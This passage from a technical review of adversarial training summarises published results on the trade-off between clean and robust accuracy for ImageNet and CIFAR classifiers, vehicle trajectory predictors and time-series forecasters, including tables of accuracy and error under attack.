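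Training on more images should help if robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning, as Schmidt and colleagues proved for the problem they studied. The second term of TRADES does not use the true label, so a developer can apply it to unlabelled photographs or to the output of an image generator.

For ImageNet, Xu and colleagues collected results for a range of adversarially trained models and added their own, which use the pretraining method MIMIR. The table shows some of them, in per cent, under AutoAttack at the usual budget of 4/255:

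| Model | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | Gradually stronger augmentation | 66.6 | 36.6 |
| ViT-S | EasyRobust | 66.4 | 39.2 |
| ViT-S | MIMIR | 71.5 | 45.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T (CNN) | MIMIR | 72.5 | 48.8 |
| ViT-B | EasyRobust | 70.6 | 43.0 |
| ViT-B | MIMIR | 77.0 | 53.8 |
| Swin-B | EasyRobust | 75.1 | 47.4 |
| Swin-B | MIMIR | 76.6 | 55.9 |
| Swin-L | MIMIR | 78.6 | 59.7 |

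In the 2021 comparison of DeiT-S with ResNet-50, adversarial training lowered DeiT-S's clean accuracy by about ten points from 76.8%. A ViT-S of the same size trained with MIMIR scores only about five points below 76.8%. But it received 800 passes of pretraining and 300 of adversarial training, while the ordinary DeiT-S received 100 passes in all. With equal training, the gap would probably be wider.

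Xu and colleagues also changed the training of a ViT-S one step at a time, which shows where the improvement comes from:

| Training of the ViT-S | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a one-step attack, no pretraining | 66.0 | 31.4 |
| Ordinary pretraining first | 67.0 | 33.7 |
| MIMIR pretraining instead | 71.0 | 37.2 |
| Two-step attack in adversarial training | 70.8 | 38.2 |
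| Stronger two-step attack | 68.8 | 42.9 |
| 300 passes of adversarial training instead of 100 | 71.0 | 46.1 |

Training against the stronger attack produced the usual trade-off, lowering clean accuracy by 2.0 points and raising robust accuracy by 4.7 points. Training for three times as long then raised both and recovered all the lost clean accuracy. The loss of clean accuracy therefore depends partly on how much computing the developer uses for training.

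Training with a weak attack saves computation but can make the network less robust. In a variant of the same experiment, a network trained with a one-step attack had a robust accuracy of only 19.3%, compared with 36.9% for a two-step attack. The researchers attributed the lower accuracy to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the one-step attack but not stronger ones.

Pretraining made an even larger difference on CIFAR-10, which has few images for a transformer to learn from. It raised the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained ViT-S from 75.4% to 88.1%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 26.2% to 53.2%. So when a network loses accuracy in adversarial training, the cause may be too little useful training rather than a real conflict between accuracy and robustness.

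More data has not helped as reliably on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues cite a ViT-B trained with AdvXL on huge web datasets, which reached 73.4% clean accuracy and 53.0% under the PGD attack. A ViT-B trained with MIMIR on ImageNet alone reached 75.7% clean accuracy and 53.0% under the stricter AutoAttack. Xu and colleagues also report that in earlier work pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k gave about the same result as training from scratch, and that pretraining with CLIP, which learns from pictures and captions, sometimes made results worse.

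The Swin-L in the table has the highest robust accuracy listed, and another Swin-L is close behind, with 78.9% clean and 59.6% robust accuracy. EVA02-B/14, one of the most accurate ordinary models that Hesse and colleagues tested, has a clean accuracy of 88%. Robust training does not account for the whole nine-point gap, since the two networks also differ in architecture and pretraining. But a developer who needs robustness at this perturbation budget gives up a lot of accuracy, and the better Swin-L still misclassifies 40% of images under attack.

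### Do the more accurate robust models resist attacks better?

Among adversarially trained models, clean and robust accuracy rise together. Across the 32 ImageNet results with AutoAttack scores that Xu and colleagues list, the correlation is about 0.90. Some of this correlation is automatic, because an image that a model misclassifies without an attack also counts as an error under attack. But the more accurate models also keep a larger share of their clean accuracy under attack. The DeiT-S in the table keeps 55% and the Swin-L keeps 76%.

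Researchers tend to publish models that beat earlier ones in both accuracy and robustness, which may strengthen the correlation between the two. Comparing architectures trained with the same method avoids this problem. Among models trained with EasyRobust, Swin-B has the highest accuracy and robust accuracy, followed by ViT-B and then ViT-S.

This is consistent with the TRADES results. For a given network and training budget, changing the weight $\beta$ trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy, but a better architecture or longer training can improve the trade-off at every value of $\beta$.

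The ranking claim is about models trained only for accuracy, so these results don't test it directly. But they are evidence against the explanation that the design choices that make an architecture accurate also make it inherently fragile. If that were true, the more accurate architectures should remain more fragile after the same robust training. For example, when Shao and colleagues attacked ordinary models at a very small budget, Swin-S/4 did much worse than the plain transformers. But when Swin-B and the plain ViT-B are given the same adversarial training, Swin-B does better on both measures. The two experiments used different sizes of Swin, but they suggest that the ordinary model's fragility came more from its training than from its design.

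### Mixing an ordinary and a robust classifier

A developer can also combine an ordinary classifier with a robust one without changing either. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, average the two classifiers' class probabilities.

It may seem that an attacker could simply mislead the ordinary classifier and spoil the average. Let the robust classifier have weight $\alpha$ and the ordinary one $1-\alpha$, and suppose an attack makes the ordinary classifier completely certain of a wrong class. The average is still right if the robust classifier's probability for the right class exceeds its probability for that wrong class by more than

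$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$, the required lead is two-thirds. If the robust classifier gives the right class 0.90 and the wrong one 0.05, its lead is 0.85, and the average still picks the right class. If it gives them 0.60 and 0.20, its lead is only 0.40, and the attack succeeds, although the robust classifier alone would have been right.

On a clean image, an ordinary classifier that is certain of the right class can correct the robust classifier's mistake. This fails only if the robust classifier's probability for the wrong class exceeds its probability for the right one by more than the same threshold of two-thirds. Mixing therefore works well if the robust classifier has high confidence when it is right under attack and low confidence when it is wrong on clean images. The researchers attribute their improvement mainly to this difference in confidence.

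They then added a network that adjusts the weight for each image, based on a detector of adversarial inputs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the combined system's accuracy was 85.21% on clean images and 38.72% under AutoAttack at 8/255. When they submitted it to RobustBench, its clean accuracy was ten points higher than any other listed CIFAR-100 model's, and only one model was more robust. They also tried adaptive attacks, which matters because an attacker could target the network that sets the weights.

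Mixing an ordinary classifier with a robust one requires running at least two networks for every image. The robustness comes almost entirely from the robust classifier, because the ordinary one has little resistance to attack. Mixing therefore recovers clean accuracy lost in adversarial training, but a developer who wants much higher robust accuracy still needs a better robust classifier.

### Predicting the paths of vehicles

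Plain adversarial training can work badly on a forecaster even when an adapted version works well. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, trained models that predict where nearby vehicles will go. An attacker could shift each point of a vehicle's past path by up to half a metre. The table gives the average distance in metres between the predicted and the true path for AgentFormer, a leading model at the time, counting the best of five predictions:

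| Training | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.86 | 5.09 |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.52 | 3.81 |
| RobustTraj, their method | 1.91 | 2.73 |

RobustTraj lowered the error under attack by 46% and raised the clean error by about 3%, or 5 centimetres. Plain adversarial training raised the clean error by 35% and gave less protection.

The plain version of adversarial training uses a weak attack. AgentFormer draws random numbers to produce several possible paths, which obscures the gradients that PGD follows. RobustTraj therefore fixes the random draw at its most likely value during the attack. It also penalises changes in the model's internal summary of the past path, keeps unaltered examples in the training data, and adds artificial but physically possible paths.

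Cao and colleagues tested these parts on a smaller version of AgentFormer. Its error under attack was 6.86 metres after ordinary training, 5.44 after plain adversarial training and 3.88 with the better attack, which provided most of the added protection. The other three parts lowered this error only to 3.69, but they recovered most of the lost accuracy on clean data, reducing the error there from 2.61 to 2.14, compared with 2.05 after ordinary training. The comparison may slightly understate the accuracy lost to robust training, because the ordinary model did not train on the artificial paths, which might have improved it as well.

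The lower error also meant fewer collisions when the researchers connected AgentFormer to a planner that steers a simulated car. Attacks of up to one metre caused ten collisions with the ordinary model and none with RobustTraj.

### Forecasters that improved on clean data

Some forecasters become more accurate on clean data after training on attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* trained a forecaster called Spacetime in the ordinary way, then fine-tuned it on attacked inputs paired with the true future values. On hourly electricity use, the clean mean absolute error fell by about 4%, from 48.2 to 46.4 kilowatts. These are the mean absolute errors on three other datasets, each in its own units:

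| Dataset | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0127 | 0.0692 | 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.6 | 7.4 | 12.1 | 10.1 |
| US births | 379 | 366 | 380 | 367 |

Clean error fell on three of the four datasets and rose by 6% on the traffic data. The study attributes the decreases to reduced overfitting, meaning that the original forecaster had partly learned the noise in its training data. That is plausible, but the fine-tuned models also received extra training, and the published results include no model given the same extra training on clean data.

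The table is also weaker evidence of added robustness than it appears. On the river data, the attack added 1.4 to the error before fine-tuning and 2.8 afterwards, so the error under attack fell only because the clean forecasts improved. On the births data, the attack hardly affected either version of the model.

*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* found a similar improvement in DeepVAR, a model that forecasts several related series together. Adversarial training, in which a second network learned to produce attacks that alter only a few series, lowered the loss on clean road-traffic data by 20% and on clean electricity data by about 25%. Training on random noise lowered these losses by 31% and 20% respectively, so the benefit on clean data does not depend on the altered inputs being adversarial.

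In other cases, adversarial training greatly reduced accuracy. *Breaking Boundaries* (Ilbert, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) compared adversarially trained LSTMs for mobile-network traffic with a system that first detects altered inputs, then cleans them and passes them to an ordinary forecaster. The best such system kept 92% of the ordinary forecaster's performance on clean data, and its mean squared error was up to 2.71 times lower than that of the adversarially trained models. Together, these figures imply that adversarial training nearly tripled the error on clean data in the worst case.

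The detector and denoiser avoid most of this loss because clean inputs usually reach the ordinary forecaster unchanged. However, Ilbert and colleagues describe building their attacks against only the ordinary forecaster. An attacker who also tried to deceive the detector might do more damage.

### Why regression may behave differently

A linear forecaster suggests why the results vary so much. If its error on a clean input is $r$, the worst squared error within an $\ell_\infty$ budget is

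$$\Big(|r| + \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|\Big)^2$$

Adversarial training therefore penalises large weights, much as developers often do deliberately to prevent overfitting. A small penalty can lower the error on new data when the training data are few or noisy, because part of each weight then fits noise. With plentiful training data, the weights mostly reflect real patterns, so the penalty raises the error. A larger attack budget strengthens the penalty in both cases. This is consistent with the large loss of accuracy in predicting mobile-network traffic, where the attacker could change readings by 10% to 40% of their full range.

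Tsipras and colleagues found that classifiers can gain in the same way when there are few training images. Unlike a classifier, a forecaster has no decision boundary, so its robust error does not split into clean error and boundary error. A forecaster that must respond strongly to its latest readings to be accurate cannot also ignore small changes in them. In the wind-power experiment, adversarial training raised the clean error of the German network by about a fifth.

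These two effects change clean error in opposite directions, so neither the gains nor the losses above are typical of regression in general. Comparing adversarial training with ordinary training plus a well-chosen penalty on the weights would help separate them. If the penalty alone gave the same clean error, the gain would come from reduced overfitting rather than from the attacks.

### Attacks outside the training budget

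Adversarial training penalises only mistakes an attacker can cause within the chosen budget. A network can be right everywhere within 4/255 of an image but wrong just beyond that distance, or wrong after a small change measured in a different norm.

Xu and colleagues attacked two ViT-S networks that had been trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was similar, at 46.2% for MIMIR and 44.0% for a rival method. Under an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.0, it was 49.1% and 37.5%. Protection carried over to $\ell_2$ attacks, but the similar $\ell_\infty$ results did not predict the larger gap between the networks under $\ell_2$.

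In forecasting, a defence can make some attacks more damaging. One attack on DeepVAR altered a randomly varying set of other electricity series to spoil the forecast for the target series. Adversarial training reduced the loss from 1.03 to 0.65 when the attack altered about nine series, but increased it from 0.72 to 0.81 when the attack altered about three. Similarly, the forecasters that Windmann and colleagues trained on PGD attacks were more robust to noise but less robust to missing and stuck readings.

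Real attackers may not keep their changes within a norm bound. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* argues that the risk of detection limits them more than the size of the change does, so it let attacks grow until a detector would raise an alarm. One of its attacks scales the input by as much as the detector should tolerate, without using gradients or access to the forecaster. On San Francisco traffic, this raised the mean absolute error to 0.26, compared with 0.07 under PGD. The study reports this attack only for forecasters without adversarial training, so its results don't show whether training on PGD attacks would protect against it.
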